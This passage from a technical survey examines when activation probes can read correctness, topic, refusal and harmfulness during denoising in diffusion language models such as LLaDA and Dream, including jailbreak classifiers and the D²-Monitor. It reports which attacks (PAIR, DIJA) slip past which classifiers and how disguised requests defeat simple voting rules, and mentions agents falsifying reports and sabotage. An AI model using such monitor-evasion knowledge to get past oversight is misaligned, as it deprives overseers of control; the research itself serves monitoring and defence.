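- masked refusals are at least $1 - \varepsilon^2$ away from the masked versions of all other answers.

The regenerated texts are then within

$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\max(1, W)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

of the distribution of refusals in general, where $W$ is the ratio of other answers to refusals. If $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and half of all answers are refusals, the bound is 0.085. At this stage of the run, the model has in effect settled on refusing but not on being polite.

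The proof has two parts. First, masked polite refusals look almost like masked refusals in general, and by the data processing inequality, regenerating the words cannot increase the difference. This contributes $\varepsilon$. Second, a masked refusal rarely looks like any other masked answer, so the model almost always completes it as a refusal. This contributes the rest. There may be no masking rate at which both conditions hold, in which case the theorem does not apply.

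A critical window is the range of masking rates over which the regenerated texts go from matching a broad group to matching a narrower one inside it. Li and colleagues work out the simplest case for masked text. There are two possible texts, equally likely, that differ at $d$ positions, and each position is masked independently with probability $m$. The masked versions are identical only if all $d$ differing positions are masked, so their total variation distance is $1 - m^d$. The window therefore runs from

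$$m = (1 - \varepsilon)^{1/d} \quad\text{down to}\quad m = \varepsilon^{2/d}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it covers masking rates from 99.5% to 79% when $d = 20$, and from 99.9% to 95.5% when $d = 100$. In a 128-word response, the choice between two texts that differ at 100 positions would then usually be settled by the time six words have been revealed, which is by step 2 in a 32-step run that reveals four words per pass.

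*Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (Chen and Wang, 2026) studies a larger collection of $2^k$ random texts, each a string of $d$ binary symbols. When $k - \ell$ symbols are visible, they look almost like coin flips, with an average total variation distance of at most $2^{-\ell/2}$. Once more than $k + \ell$ symbols are visible, the best possible guess recovers the whole text with an average error of at most $2^{-\ell}$. For texts of 1,000 symbols with $k = 300$ and $\ell = 10$, the distance is at most about 3% with 290 symbols visible, and the error is at most 0.1% with more than 310 visible. Chen and Wang show that the window takes up a smaller share of the process in masked diffusion than in Gaussian diffusion, which adds continuous noise, or uniform diffusion, which replaces words at random.

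These results cover an idealised masked text model, but not LLaDA or Dream as people normally run them. Li and colleagues assume that the masking process does not depend on the text, and that the sampler draws from the exact distribution of complete texts given the visible words. Revealing one random position at a time could satisfy both assumptions if the model's predictions are consistent with each other. Revealing the words the model is most confident about first breaks the first assumption, and drawing several words in one pass breaks the second because the model draws each word separately. Real language is also far more redundant than random binary strings. The martingale argument holds without these assumptions, but it cannot be used to predict whether a behaviour becomes fixed suddenly or gradually.

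In left-to-right models, the chance of reaching a particular answer can change suddenly during generation. Li and colleagues cut off responses at various points and had the model finish each one 100 times. In 42% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses on a mathematics benchmark, the chance of reaching the original answer jumped by more than 0.5 between neighbouring cuts. The same experiment on a masked diffusion model would show whether this chance changes as abruptly there.

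### Controls for an early signal

An early prediction is most interesting if it comes from a plan the model has formed but not yet written down. A high AUC could also come from the prompt, from words already in the response, or from how the researcher fitted and selected the probe. Each control rules out one of these other explanations.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Several samples per prompt | Some prompts lead to the behaviour more often than others |
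| Prompt-only probe | The prompt already gives the outcome away |
| Text-only classifier | The revealed words already give the outcome away |
| Shuffled labels | The fitting procedure finds patterns in noise |
| Held-out choice of layer and step | The best result among many is partly luck |

Suppose half of the prompts lead to refusal 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A probe that distinguishes the two types of prompt has an AUC of 0.90 at step 0, before the model has written anything. Comparing only runs of the same prompt removes this advantage, but it requires several random samples per prompt and prompts that produce both outcomes. Zhang and colleagues did the equivalent by subtracting the average of each scene's 16 candidates from both the activations and the quality scores.

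In a masked diffusion model, all runs of the same prompt start from identical text, so with the same settings their activations at step 0 are identical. A probe at that step must have a within-prompt AUC of exactly 0.5, and any other value points to an error in the experiment. This doesn't apply to driving planners, because each candidate starts from its own random noise.

Chiu and Liu tried using probe scores at step 1 to pick the best of five runs per request, but this did not improve the results at all. They conclude that the early signal reflects the difficulty of the request. That is likely, but only about two of the 256 response positions held words at step 1, so the runs may have differed too little for any predictor to choose between them. Finishing many samples from those step-1 states would settle the question.

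A researcher who has only one run per prompt can compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the prompt. This baseline can be the probe's own result at step 0 or a probe on a different model. Chiu and Liu used a left-to-right model, and on most tasks its probe predicted correctness about as well as the diffusion models' probes did at step 0. A weak baseline makes any later gain look larger, so the prompt-only probe should have the same amount of training data and the same choice of layers as the probe it is compared with.

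**Text-only classifier.** By step 10, the response may already contain "Sorry, I cannot". A classifier given the prompt and the partly filled text, including the mask positions, measures how much that text reveals. In standard sampling, the text determines the activations, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could always match the probe. The comparison therefore tests whether the activations make the outcome easier to read, and its result depends on the classifier's strength. Chiu and Liu's version used only a few features, such as length and format markers, which makes it a weak baseline. The model's confidence in its predicted words is another signal to compare with the probe.

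**Shuffled labels.** Refitting the probe on randomly assigned labels shows what AUC the procedure produces by chance. In Chiu and Liu's experiments, this was 0.53 to 0.58 rather than 0.50, because they reported the best of many combinations of layer and region. With 257 programming tasks, 41% of them solved, the AUC of a probe with no predictive power has a standard error of about 0.037, so the best of 20 such independent probes would average 0.57.

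Shuffling labels across all prompts removes every real signal. Shuffling them only among runs of the same prompt keeps the differences between prompts, so a probe that still does well afterwards must be relying on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled labels within scenes, their probe picked slightly worse routes than chance.

The researcher should choose the layer, positions and step on one set of prompts and measure the AUC on another. When Chiu and Liu repeated their analysis with a separate selection stage, the AUC fell by 0.01 on average and by 0.07 at most. All runs of a prompt have to stay in the same set, because otherwise the probe can learn which prompts usually lead to refusal and recognise them in the test.

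### Defining the onset

The onset of readability is the first denoising step at which a probe predicts the behaviour better than stated controls by a stated amount. If $A(t)$ is the probe's AUC on held-out prompts, $C_1(t), C_2(t), \dots$ are the AUCs of the controls, and $\delta$ is the required lead, then

$$t_{\text{onset}} = \min\{\,t : A(t) - \max_j C_j(t) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

Suppose $\delta = 0.05$ and the prompt-only probe has an AUC of 0.80. At step 8, the activation probe reaches 0.86 and the text-only classifier 0.84, a lead of only 0.02. At step 12, they reach 0.91 and 0.85, a lead of 0.06, so the onset is step 12. If the prompt-only probe were the only control, the onset would be step 8 or earlier, which is why an onset is hard to interpret without knowing which controls were used.

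Lu measures commitment as the earliest step after which the model's prediction for a word no longer changes. Lu can calculate this step only when the run is over, because a prediction that has been stable for ten steps may still change at the next. An onset, however, comes from many earlier runs, so it can be used to choose when a monitor starts reading.

Testing every step also creates many chances for a false onset. If each of 32 steps has an independent 5% chance of showing a sufficient lead by luck, the probability of at least one false onset is 81%. Neighbouring steps are usually correlated, which lowers this probability but does not eliminate the problem. The researcher can confirm the chosen step on new prompts. Requiring the lead to last for several steps also helps, although it could exclude a real signal that is linearly readable only briefly.

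The gaps between measured steps limit how precisely the onset can be located. Chiu and Liu recorded activations at steps 0, 1, 4, 16, 32, 64 and 127, so a behaviour first found readable at step 127 could have become readable at any step from 65 to 127. When the number of words per pass varies, a report of the onset should also give the value of $r$.

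## Measurements of when properties of the output become readable

The closest thing to a measured onset comes from Chiu and Liu, who probed LLaDA and Dream at seven points in each run to predict whether the finished answer would be correct. They used four tasks:

- 272 requests for data in JSON, a structured text format, where the answer has to parse and match a reference
- the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K
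- 257 short programming tasks, where the code has to pass every test
- 1,172 multiple-choice science questions

Each run took 128 steps to reveal a response of 512 positions for mathematics (about four per step) or 256 for the other tasks (about two per step). Chiu and Liu fitted a separate logistic regression for every combination of checkpoint, layer and quarter of the response.

| Task | Model | Correct answers | AUC at step 0 | Highest AUC | Gain |
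|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | LLaDA | 48.5% | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| JSON | Dream | 46.0% | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | LLaDA | 66.3% | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Mathematics | Dream | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Code | LLaDA | 40.9% | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Code | Dream | 44.4% | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Science | LLaDA | 78.2% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Science | Dream | 74.5% | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

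Chiu and Liu report that the AUC for JSON starts at about 0.8 and rises by only about 0.04, while for the other three tasks it starts lower and rises by 0.08 to 0.11. The contrast is clear for Dream but weak for LLaDA, where the AUC rises nearly as much for JSON as for the other tasks.

An AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03 when measured on 272 JSON requests and about 0.01 when measured on 1,319 mathematics problems. The highest of seven values also tends to exceed the first slightly by chance alone. The rise in mathematics is therefore the best supported of the four.

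On science questions, the AUC of a probe predicting whether Dream's answer was correct stayed near 0.61 until step 64 and was 0.71 at step 127. Chiu and Liu conclude that the model has to finish almost all of its denoising before correctness becomes predictable. But they took no reading between those two steps, and by step 127 the response is 99% filled in. The probe may be detecting which answer letter the model chose, since the letter alone predicts correctness with an AUC of 0.68.

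### Why the signal at step 0 looks like difficulty

At step 0, a probe may only be detecting which questions are hard. Chiu and Liu's comparison probe on Qwen-2.5-7B, which predicted whether the diffusion models would succeed, scored 0.74 on JSON, 0.69 on mathematics, 0.76 on code and 0.67 on science.

On the last three tasks, the Qwen probe's score is within 0.02 of LLaDA's at step 0. On science, Qwen's activations predicted Dream's outcome better than Dream's own activations did. Qwen never processes the masked response, so whatever its probe detects must come from the question. The diffusion models did better only on JSON, by 0.04 to 0.06, which is not much more than the sampling error.

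Picking the best of five runs by their scores at step 1 gained nothing, which supports the same conclusion. However, Chiu and Liu report this test only for JSON, where denoising adds the least to AUC. A more informative test would score five runs of the same mathematics problem at step 32 or 64. If the highest-scoring run were correct more often than a random one, the later gain in AUC would have to come from the run itself rather than the question.

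### Layers and positions

LLaDA's best layer was between 22 and 28 at almost every checkpoint for JSON, mathematics and science, but for code it varied between 15 and 31. Dream's best layer was between 15 and 25 for mathematics, code and science, close to the 18 to 27 that Chiu and Liu found for Qwen on the same tasks. In mathematics, the best layer moved by only four layers in either model over the whole run, so a monitor could probably use one fixed layer.

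JSON is the exception, as Dream's best layer was between 17 and 23 up to step 16, then dropped to between 4 and 7. Chiu and Liu suggest that diffusion training preserved Qwen's organisation for tasks that need reasoning but let the model handle simpler tasks in lower layers. The drop may have a simpler explanation, since a quarter of the response is in place by step 32 and shallow layers hold the revealed brackets and field names fairly directly. With so few requests, the best layer could also jump by chance if several layers perform about equally well.

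Chiu and Liu compared a single average over the whole response with splitting it into two and four regions, and the highest AUC varied by less than 0.03 in every case. Every run used the same number of steps, so $r$ was the same for all requests at a given checkpoint and the mixture effect could not affect the probe. One average over the response seems to be enough for correctness. But correctness usually depends on the whole answer, so this may not carry over to a harmful instruction in one sentence of a long answer.

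### How much of the signal is length

Wrong answers may differ in length from right ones, and activations carry a lot of information about length. Chiu and Liu trained the same kind of probe to predict whether an answer would be longer than the median, and it scored between 0.78 and 0.99. Length was easier to predict than correctness in six of the eight combinations of task and model.

They then retrained the correctness probes on subsets in which right and wrong answers had the same distribution of lengths.

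| Task | LLaDA, all answers | LLaDA, matched | Dream, all answers | Dream, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Code | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Science | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Length explains none of the result for code and science. It explains much of the result for JSON on Dream, where the length-matched AUC of 0.75 is about what Qwen's probe achieved from the question alone. Matching prompt length instead lowered the AUC by 0.02 on average.

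These figures are the highest AUCs over the run, so they don't show how much of the rise during denoising comes from length. In LLaDA's mathematics runs, matching for length lowered the highest AUC by 0.04, half the size of the gain since step 0. Measuring the length-matched AUC at all seven checkpoints would show whether matching also reduces the gain.

### Stopping runs that look likely to fail

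Chiu and Liu also simulated a monitor that stops a run at the first checkpoint where the probe gives a probability of failure above 80%. They report that this saves between 36% and 98% of the computation, depending on the task and model.

Those percentages cover only the runs that the monitor stops. A run stopped at step $t$ has used $t+1$ of 128 passes, so it counts as a saving of

$$1 - \frac{t+1}{128}.$$

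In the simulation, stopped runs for JSON on LLaDA ended after two passes on average, which saved 98.4% of their passes. If the monitor stopped 40% of all runs, it would save about 39% of passes overall. These figures don't include the compute used by the probe.

Accuracy gives a better idea of the monitor's value. On JSON with LLaDA, the probe classified 73.5% of requests correctly, compared with 51.5% for always guessing the more common outcome. On science questions, the probe's accuracy was 79.6% and the baseline's was 78.2%, so the probe was hardly worth using there. A stopped run produces no answer, so every false alarm deprives the user of an answer that would have been right.

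In Dream's mathematics runs, raising the threshold made predictions more accurate but saved fewer passes. At a threshold of 60%, the stopped runs saved 85% of their passes, but the predictions were only 56.9% accurate, below the 61.5% from always guessing "correct". At 90%, accuracy rose to 74.8%, but the stopped runs used about 120 of their 128 passes on average, a saving of 6%. Almost all confident predictions of failure in mathematics came at the end of a run.

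### When topic, sentiment and style emerge

Correctness is a demanding property because the model may have to work out the answer first. Zhou and colleagues studied simpler properties: whether a text is about sport, positive, or formal. They used MDLM, LLaDA, Dream and SEDD, which has the same size and architecture as MDLM but a different training loss.

To find relevant features, the researchers masked some words in labelled texts and ran the texts through each model and its sparse autoencoders. For topic, they compared sports news with business news and kept the 20 features at each layer most strongly associated with sport. They then generated 5,000 texts with each model and recorded these features at every step. A separate text classifier selected the finished texts that clearly had the property, which for topic left 7% to 18% of the texts.

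They divided each run into eight equal blocks of steps. If $\bar a$ is a feature's average activation over the selected texts, the share of its growth that falls in block $b$ is

$$f_b = \frac{\max(0,\ \bar a_{\text{end of }b} - \bar a_{\text{start of }b})}{\sum_{b'} \max(0,\ \bar a_{\text{end of }b'} - \bar a_{\text{start of }b'})}.$$

In MDLM's deepest measured layer, the readability of topic reached half of its growth by step 22 of 1,024, or 2% of the run. The readability of sentiment reached that point at step 232, or 23%. In SEDD, three quarters of the growth in topic readability occurred in the first eighth of the run.

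The larger models behaved differently. In LLaDA, about 72% of the growth in sentiment came in the first eighth, compared with only 27% to 35% of the growth in topic and style. Topic therefore came after sentiment in LLaDA, the reverse of the order in MDLM. Dream showed no growth in the first six blocks for any property or layer.

Some of these profiles are more reliable than others. The profile for informal style changed considerably when Zhou and colleagues divided the run into four or sixteen blocks instead of eight. The profile for topic at layer 14 of LLaDA was based on only 346 usable texts and never became stable.

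### Why feature growth is not probe accuracy

Zhou and colleagues tracked the feature's growth only in texts that had the property. An AUC also depends on the texts that lack the property and on how much the feature varies within each group, so growth and AUC can change independently. The growth measurements therefore don't establish that a topic monitor should start at 2% of the run on MDLM and wait for the last quarter on Dream.

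The table shows two invented cases, with normally distributed values and the same standard deviation in both groups.

| | Sports texts, average | Other texts, average | Standard deviation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, early | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Case A, late | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Case B, early | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Case B, late | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.92 |

In case A, the feature triples but the probe does not improve. The probe becomes much better in case B, even though the feature does not grow.

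Growth also leaves out anything already present at step 0. If a prompt asks for a football report, the topic can be readable on the first pass, and a feature that is already strong then has little room to grow. This does not affect MDLM and SEDD, which generated text without a prompt, so every run started from the same row of masks. LLaDA and Dream continued ten neutral openings such as "I think this is".

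Dream's late growth may have little to do with the three properties. Rulli and colleagues found a general shift in Dream's activations at the very end of denoising, which could raise many features at once. Consistent with this, all three properties have nearly the same profile in Dream, while their profiles differ in the other models. Some information is also available earlier, since Chiu and Liu's probe on Dream reached 0.80 for JSON at step 0. Tracking the same features in texts without the property would show how much of the late growth is specific to it.

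Some evidence suggests that the timing of growth affects the output. Zhou and colleagues pushed the features towards a target property, either equally at every step or mostly during the blocks where the features normally grow. Where both methods controlled the property equally well, the timed version gave better text in 82% of comparisons. The timed version also improved quality over the next-best way of using the same features in 24 of 28 conditions. The four exceptions were all in Dream, as one would expect if its growth is largely a general shift.

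The experiment also helps show which positions a monitor should read. At each step, Zhou and colleagues divided a feature's average at masked positions by the sum of its averages at masked and revealed positions. A result of 0.8 means that the feature is four times as strong at masked positions. For topic in MDLM, the result was between 0.55 and 0.80 early in the run, so the features were active at positions that had no word yet. For sentiment, it was about 0.10 at layer 5 and 0.65 at layer 7, so a sentiment monitor on MDLM should read revealed positions at layer 5 and masked positions at layer 7. In LLaDA, topic features were stronger at masked positions in layers 8 to 14 and at revealed positions in deeper layers.

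### When the answer itself settles

Timing can also be measured without a probe, from the words that a model predicts at each pass. In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tracked LLaDA's top prediction at every position while it solved GSM8K problems in 256 positions, and recorded the first step at which these predictions contained the correct answer.

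| Remasking rule | Prompt | Correct answer by a quarter of the steps | By half of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one block | standard | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| Low-confidence, blocks of 32 | standard | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Low-confidence, blocks of 32 | with "Answer:" added | 59.7% | 75.8% |

The best-known figure, 97%, applies to random remasking, which is less accurate. With 128 positions, LLaDA solved 63.8% of the problems using random remasking and 71.3% using the low-confidence rule. The two settings in the table also differ in block size. With blocks of 32, only the first half of the response is complete after half of the steps, and the answer to a mathematics problem usually comes near the end.

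Adding "Answer:" tripled the share of answers that appeared by the halfway point of denoising. The added text fixes the answer's position, so the model only has to predict its content. Much of the apparent delay with the standard prompt may therefore come from uncertainty about position. A template that fixes the answer's position might similarly help a monitor for short answers.

The percentages cover only problems that LLaDA eventually solved, and Li and colleagues needed the correct answer to recognise an early match. A monitor in use doesn't have that answer. Li and colleagues' stopping rule, Prophet, works without it by measuring the gap between the scores of the two leading candidates for each word, averaged over the region where the answer should be. Once the gap is large enough, the model fills in all the remaining words at once. The required gap falls from 7.5 to 2.5 over the run.

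With Prophet, LLaDA stopped after about 160 of 256 passes on GSM8K and solved 77.9% of the problems, compared with 77.1% for complete runs. This result covers all the problems, not only those LLaDA solved, and supports the view that answers settle early. The speedup depended on the task. Prophet made Dream 3.4 times as fast on Sudoku, but LLaDA only 1.2 times as fast on a coding benchmark. On a test of pronoun resolution, stopping early lowered LLaDA's score by 3.3 points.

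*Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier stopping rules of this kind break down on long texts. Its rule averages the gap over the whole response and smoothly lowers the gap required to stop as generation proceeds. On fine-tuned models, the rule made generation 3.8 to 4 times as fast and kept at least 99.8% of the average score on tests that included summaries and translations. So long answers can settle early too, but confidence in one small region is poor evidence that they have.

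### Answers that appear and are then lost

The answer in an early draft can differ from the final one. In *Time Is a Feature*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) checked LLaDA's complete draft at every step, including its guesses at masked positions. In one problem, the draft contained the correct answer, 25, at step 55 but a wrong one, 2, at the last step, 64. In the library example, the answer likewise changed from "ten" to "nine".

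| Task | Response positions | Correct at the end | Correct at any step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 78.2% | 80.3% |
| MATH500, harder mathematics | 128 | 27.4% | 40.2% |
| MATH500 | 512 | 35.8% | 47.2% |
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | 128 | 20.3% | 28.1% |

On GSM8K with 128 positions, 12% of runs had a correct draft at some stage but still failed, and these make up 38% of all failed runs. With 512 positions, such runs almost disappear on GSM8K but not on the harder problems.

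The last column overstates how often the model had worked out the answer, because a draft that keeps changing has many chances to be right by luck. When Wang and colleagues chose each answer by a vote across drafts, giving later drafts more weight, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 68.5% to 70.1%. Evidently, most of the correct answers that appeared in earlier drafts but not in the final one did not win the vote. Runs whose drafts kept changing in meaning were also wrong more often.

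Chiu and Liu take their flat AUC for JSON as a sign that such changes affect only the visible text, not the underlying activations. Their baseline weakens this argument. If the probe mostly detects how difficult the request is, its AUC would stay flat even if the model's forecast of the answer changed.

Lost answers also complicate training a monitor. A probe trained on final results would classify a run as a failure at step 55 even if the draft at that step was right. A probe trained on draft labels would instead learn whether the current draft is correct. Final results are suitable labels for a monitor that has to predict the outcome, but an experiment to find out when the model reaches an answer also needs labels for the drafts.

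### Refusal, harm and deception

The properties that matter most for safety are whether the model will comply with a harmful request, deceive the user, sabotage a task or behave differently because it suspects a test. Published work on diffusion models comes closest to measuring the first, but much of it labels the request rather than what the model then does.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) trained two linear classifiers on 1,024 harmful and 1,024 harmless requests. The first used the average activation over the prompt, from a pass without any response positions. The second used the average over the response positions at step 0, when all of them are masked. The second classifier worked best when trained on activations from several early steps, even though it classified requests at step 0.

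The classifiers were tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The table gives the share of attacks on LLaDA that passed the classifier and produced a harmful answer.

| Attack | No classifier | Prompt | Masked response | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, automatic rewording | 100% | 1.7% | 30.0% | 0.6% |
| DIJA, mask symbols inside the prompt | 97.1% | 63.4% | 6.3% | 8.6% |
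| Average of nine attacks | 63.3% | 11.3% | 11.6% | 3.3% |

Neither set of positions was better overall, and each caught attacks the other missed. DIJA probably defeats the prompt classifier because its prompts contain mask symbols, which ordinary requests lack. On Dream, an average of 32% of attacks succeeded against the response classifier, compared with 20% against the prompt classifier and 13% against the combination.

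Masked positions therefore hold information about harmful requests before the model generates any text, but it is less clear what kind of information. Hazimeh and colleagues gave every harmful request the same label, whether LLaDA refused it or complied, so their classifier may have detected information that predicts the answer, or only information about the request that reached the response positions through attention. Liu and colleagues cover every denoising step, but they too label the request rather than the response.

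*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) measured how closely LLaDA's activations align with a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. For harmful prompts, the alignment was weak early in the first block and strong by its end. This does not show that a probe would work better by then, since other changes during denoising could also move activations along that direction.

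Lee and colleagues then followed the positions that scored above the normal range when the sampler revealed them. After 96 more steps, 72% of these positions still scored high in successful jailbreaks and 60% in failed ones, so persistence alone distinguishes the two outcomes poorly. Their defence also includes a linear classifier that uses the revealed words' activations to decide whether the answer is unsafe. It reads them only once, after the first block, so it cannot show when the activations first indicated an unsafe answer.

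*Beyond Token Positions* (2026) gave LLaDA and Dream harmful instructions and recorded the denoising steps and positions where typical refusal words were most often the leading prediction. These were mainly early steps and positions near the start of the response. When a refusal shows up in the predicted words this early, an activation probe has little time to detect it first. It would probably have to do so at step 0 or in the first few passes.

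| Source | Property | What the label describes | Signal | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and Liu | correctness | the finished answer | activations | seven checkpoints |
| Zhou and colleagues | topic, sentiment, style | the finished text | autoencoder features | all |
| *DeMTS* | false or unsupported statements | the finished answer | uncertainty of predicted words | all |
| Hazimeh and colleagues | harmfulness | the request | activations | decision at step 0 |
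| Liu and colleagues | harmfulness | the request | activations | all |
| *Beyond Token Positions* | refusal | the predicted words | predicted words | all |

*DeMTS* (2026) detects factual errors using the model's uncertainty about each word at each denoising step.

There appear to be no published step-by-step probes for deception, sabotage or awareness of being tested in diffusion language models. Outside diffusion language models, *AgentDecept* (2026) used activations from GLM-4.7-Flash to detect falsified reports by AI agents, with an AUC of 0.979. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 57% of the cases. These results don't show how detection varies across denoising steps.

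The properties measured so far are proxies for intended behaviour, and some are poor ones. A probe for incorrect code learns mainly from tasks that the model found too hard. Deliberate sabotage would also occur on easy tasks, where a probe that relied on difficulty would predict correct code. Code with a hidden flaw could also pass every test and count as correct. Harmfulness is a closer proxy for compliance, but a probe trained on requests cannot separate a refusal from a harmful answer to the same request. Testing whether a probe can detect compliance would require comparing different answers to the same harmful request, using labels based on the answers.

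## Combining readings from several denoising steps

After pooling over positions, a monitor on a 32-step LLaDA run has one activation per layer at each step. It can use the activations from one step or combine those from all 32 into a single score. In the formulas below, $h_t$ is the pooled activation at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $z_t = w \cdot h_t - c$ is a linear probe's margin at that step.

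### Five rules and their costs

Liu and colleagues compare five ways of using the denoising steps. The last column gives the number of additions and multiplications per request for an 8-billion-parameter LLaDA model with 32 steps.

| Rule | Score | Cost | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | $z_{T-1}$ | $2D$ | 0.008 million |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t z_t$ | $TD + 2D$ | 0.14 million |
| Majority vote | share of steps with $z_t > 0$ | $2TD$ | 0.26 million |
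| Attention | $f\left(\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right)$ | about $2TDa + 2DK$ | 35.7 million |
| Recurrent network | $u \cdot m_{T-1}$ | $2TDp$ plus the updates | 163 million |

Here $D = 4{,}096$ is the width of the activation, and $a = 128$, $K = 256$ and $p = 512$ are the sizes of the probes' internal layers.

As with positions, a linear probe can score the average activation across steps, so the mean needs only a running total. The vote uses only the sign of each step's margin, so one extreme step cannot outweigh the others, but a margin of 0.1 counts as much as a margin of 3.

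The attention rule works like attention over positions, with steps in their place. Its weights are

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{v \cdot \tanh(A h_t)}}{\sum_s e^{v \cdot \tanh(A h_s)}},$$

where training sets the matrix $A$ and the vector $v$. A small network $f$ then classifies the weighted average. The formula contains no step number, so shuffling the steps would not change the score. The probe can still learn to favour late steps, because the activations themselves carry a signal of denoising progress.

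A recurrent network reads the steps in order and updates a summary after each one:

$$m_t = G(m_{t-1},\, P h_t).$$

The matrix $P$ compresses the activation to 512 numbers, and $G$ controls how much of the old summary to keep. Liu and colleagues use an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. Of the five rules, only this one depends directly on the order of the steps, so it could learn to detect a score that rises or falls during the run.

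Even the LSTM, which requires the most computation of any rule, requires little compared with the model. With 228 positions, 32 passes of an 8-billion-parameter model take roughly 120 trillion operations, about 700,000 times as many as the LSTM. The figures in the table leave out the averaging over positions, which takes about 30 million additions, far more operations than any of the linear rules.

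### When extra steps help

The benefit of combining readings from more steps depends on when the signal appears and how strongly the noise is correlated between steps. Suppose a harmful request raises a probe's score by 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at each step and a correlation of 0.5 between any two steps. The table gives the AUC for a 32-step run.

| Rule | Signal at all 32 steps | Signal only at the last 8 |
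|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Mean of all steps | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Mean of the last 8 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Mean of the last 8 minus mean of the first 24 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

If the signal is present at every step, the mean over all steps works better than the last step alone, but the mean over eight steps works almost as well as the mean over 32. If the signal appears late, including the early steps dilutes it. Subtracting the early scores from the late ones then cancels their shared noise, as with unaffected positions. This subtraction is useless for a request that scores high from the start. An LSTM can learn the subtraction, but a plain mean and the attention rule cannot, because their weights are all positive.

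Neighbouring steps of a real run probably share more noise than this. If the noise had a correlation of 0.9 between steps and every step carried a signal, the mean over all 32 steps would have an AUC of only 0.77, compared with 0.76 for the last step alone.

A monitor can also use weights set in advance to favor later steps. *TRE* (2026) does this to detect hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported answers. At each step, it adds up the entropy of the predictions for the words being revealed. It gives late steps larger weights because the totals for hallucinated and correct answers differ mainly near the end of the run. Part of that difference may come from the reveal order, since a confidence-based sampler reveals uncertain words last.

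Using fixed weights also assumes that the signal follows a similar course in every run. *DynHD* (2026) reports that the range, trend and shape of entropy curves often vary between questions. It therefore models the whole trend and criticises an earlier detector, TraceDet, for using only a few key steps. *DeMTS* keeps even more detail, treating the uncertainty at each position as its own time series. All three methods rely mainly on the uncertainty of predicted words, so their results do not settle which steps an activation monitor should read.

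### How D²-Monitor works

D²-Monitor uses the steps to decide which requests need a more powerful probe. Its procedure for a new request is:

1. At each step, average the activations at one layer over all positions in the prompt and response.
2. Compute a linear probe's margin $z_t$ for each average.
3. Count the steps whose margin is close to zero, $n = \#\{t : |z_t| < \tau\}$. Liu and colleagues call these hesitation steps.
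4. If $n$ is at most $\lambda$, classify the request by a majority vote over the linear probe's margins.
5. If $n$ is greater than $\lambda$, give the larger probe the activations from the first hesitation step to the last, and use its answer instead.

The larger probe is either a small two-layer network applied to the average over this span, or the attention rule followed by a network of the same kind.

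Here are invented margins from an eight-step run for two harmful requests, one blunt and one disguised as fiction. The monitor has $\tau = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 3$, and a positive margin means "harmful".

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt request | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Disguised request | 2.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

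The blunt request has no hesitation steps, and the vote correctly classifies it as harmful by eight to none. The simple rules give different results for the disguised request. Its last margin is −0.6 and the vote is three to five against classifying it as harmful, so both of those rules would miss it. Its mean margin is 0.1, just above the threshold, so averaging would flag it, but only because of the large value at step 0.

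The disguised request has five hesitation steps (1, 2, 3, 5 and 6), which is more than $\lambda$, so D²-Monitor passes the activations from steps 1 to 6 to the larger probe. These include step 4, even though its margin of −0.7 is outside the hesitation range. If the larger probe returns a positive score, the monitor flags the request despite the vote. With $\lambda = 5$, the monitor would have followed the vote and missed the request.

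Before training the larger probe, Liu and colleagues identify the hard training requests. They divide the training set into parts and score each part with a probe fitted to the others, so that overfitting doesn't inflate the margins. They then train the larger probe only on activations in the span, from requests with at least one hesitation step. They choose $\tau$ so that about half of the requests have a hesitation step, and pick the $\lambda$ that works best on validation data.

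The count of hesitation steps does identify requests that the linear probe is more likely to misclassify. On the fine-tuned LLaDA, the probe's F1 score was about 90% for requests with no hesitation steps and between 55% and 77% for those with the most. Counting steps with high entropy or low confidence separated easy from hard requests less sharply, with F1 levelling off at 75% to 80%. The result for hesitation steps is unsurprising, since a probe is most likely to misclassify requests near its threshold. These scores don't show whether a larger probe does better on the hard requests.

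### Results on four LLaDA models

Liu and colleagues tested D²-Monitor on the base and fine-tuned versions of LLaDA, on LLaDA 1.5, and on the 16-billion-parameter LLaDA 2.0 mini. They used three collections of labelled requests:

- WildGuardMix, with 86,800 training and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to evade safety classifiers
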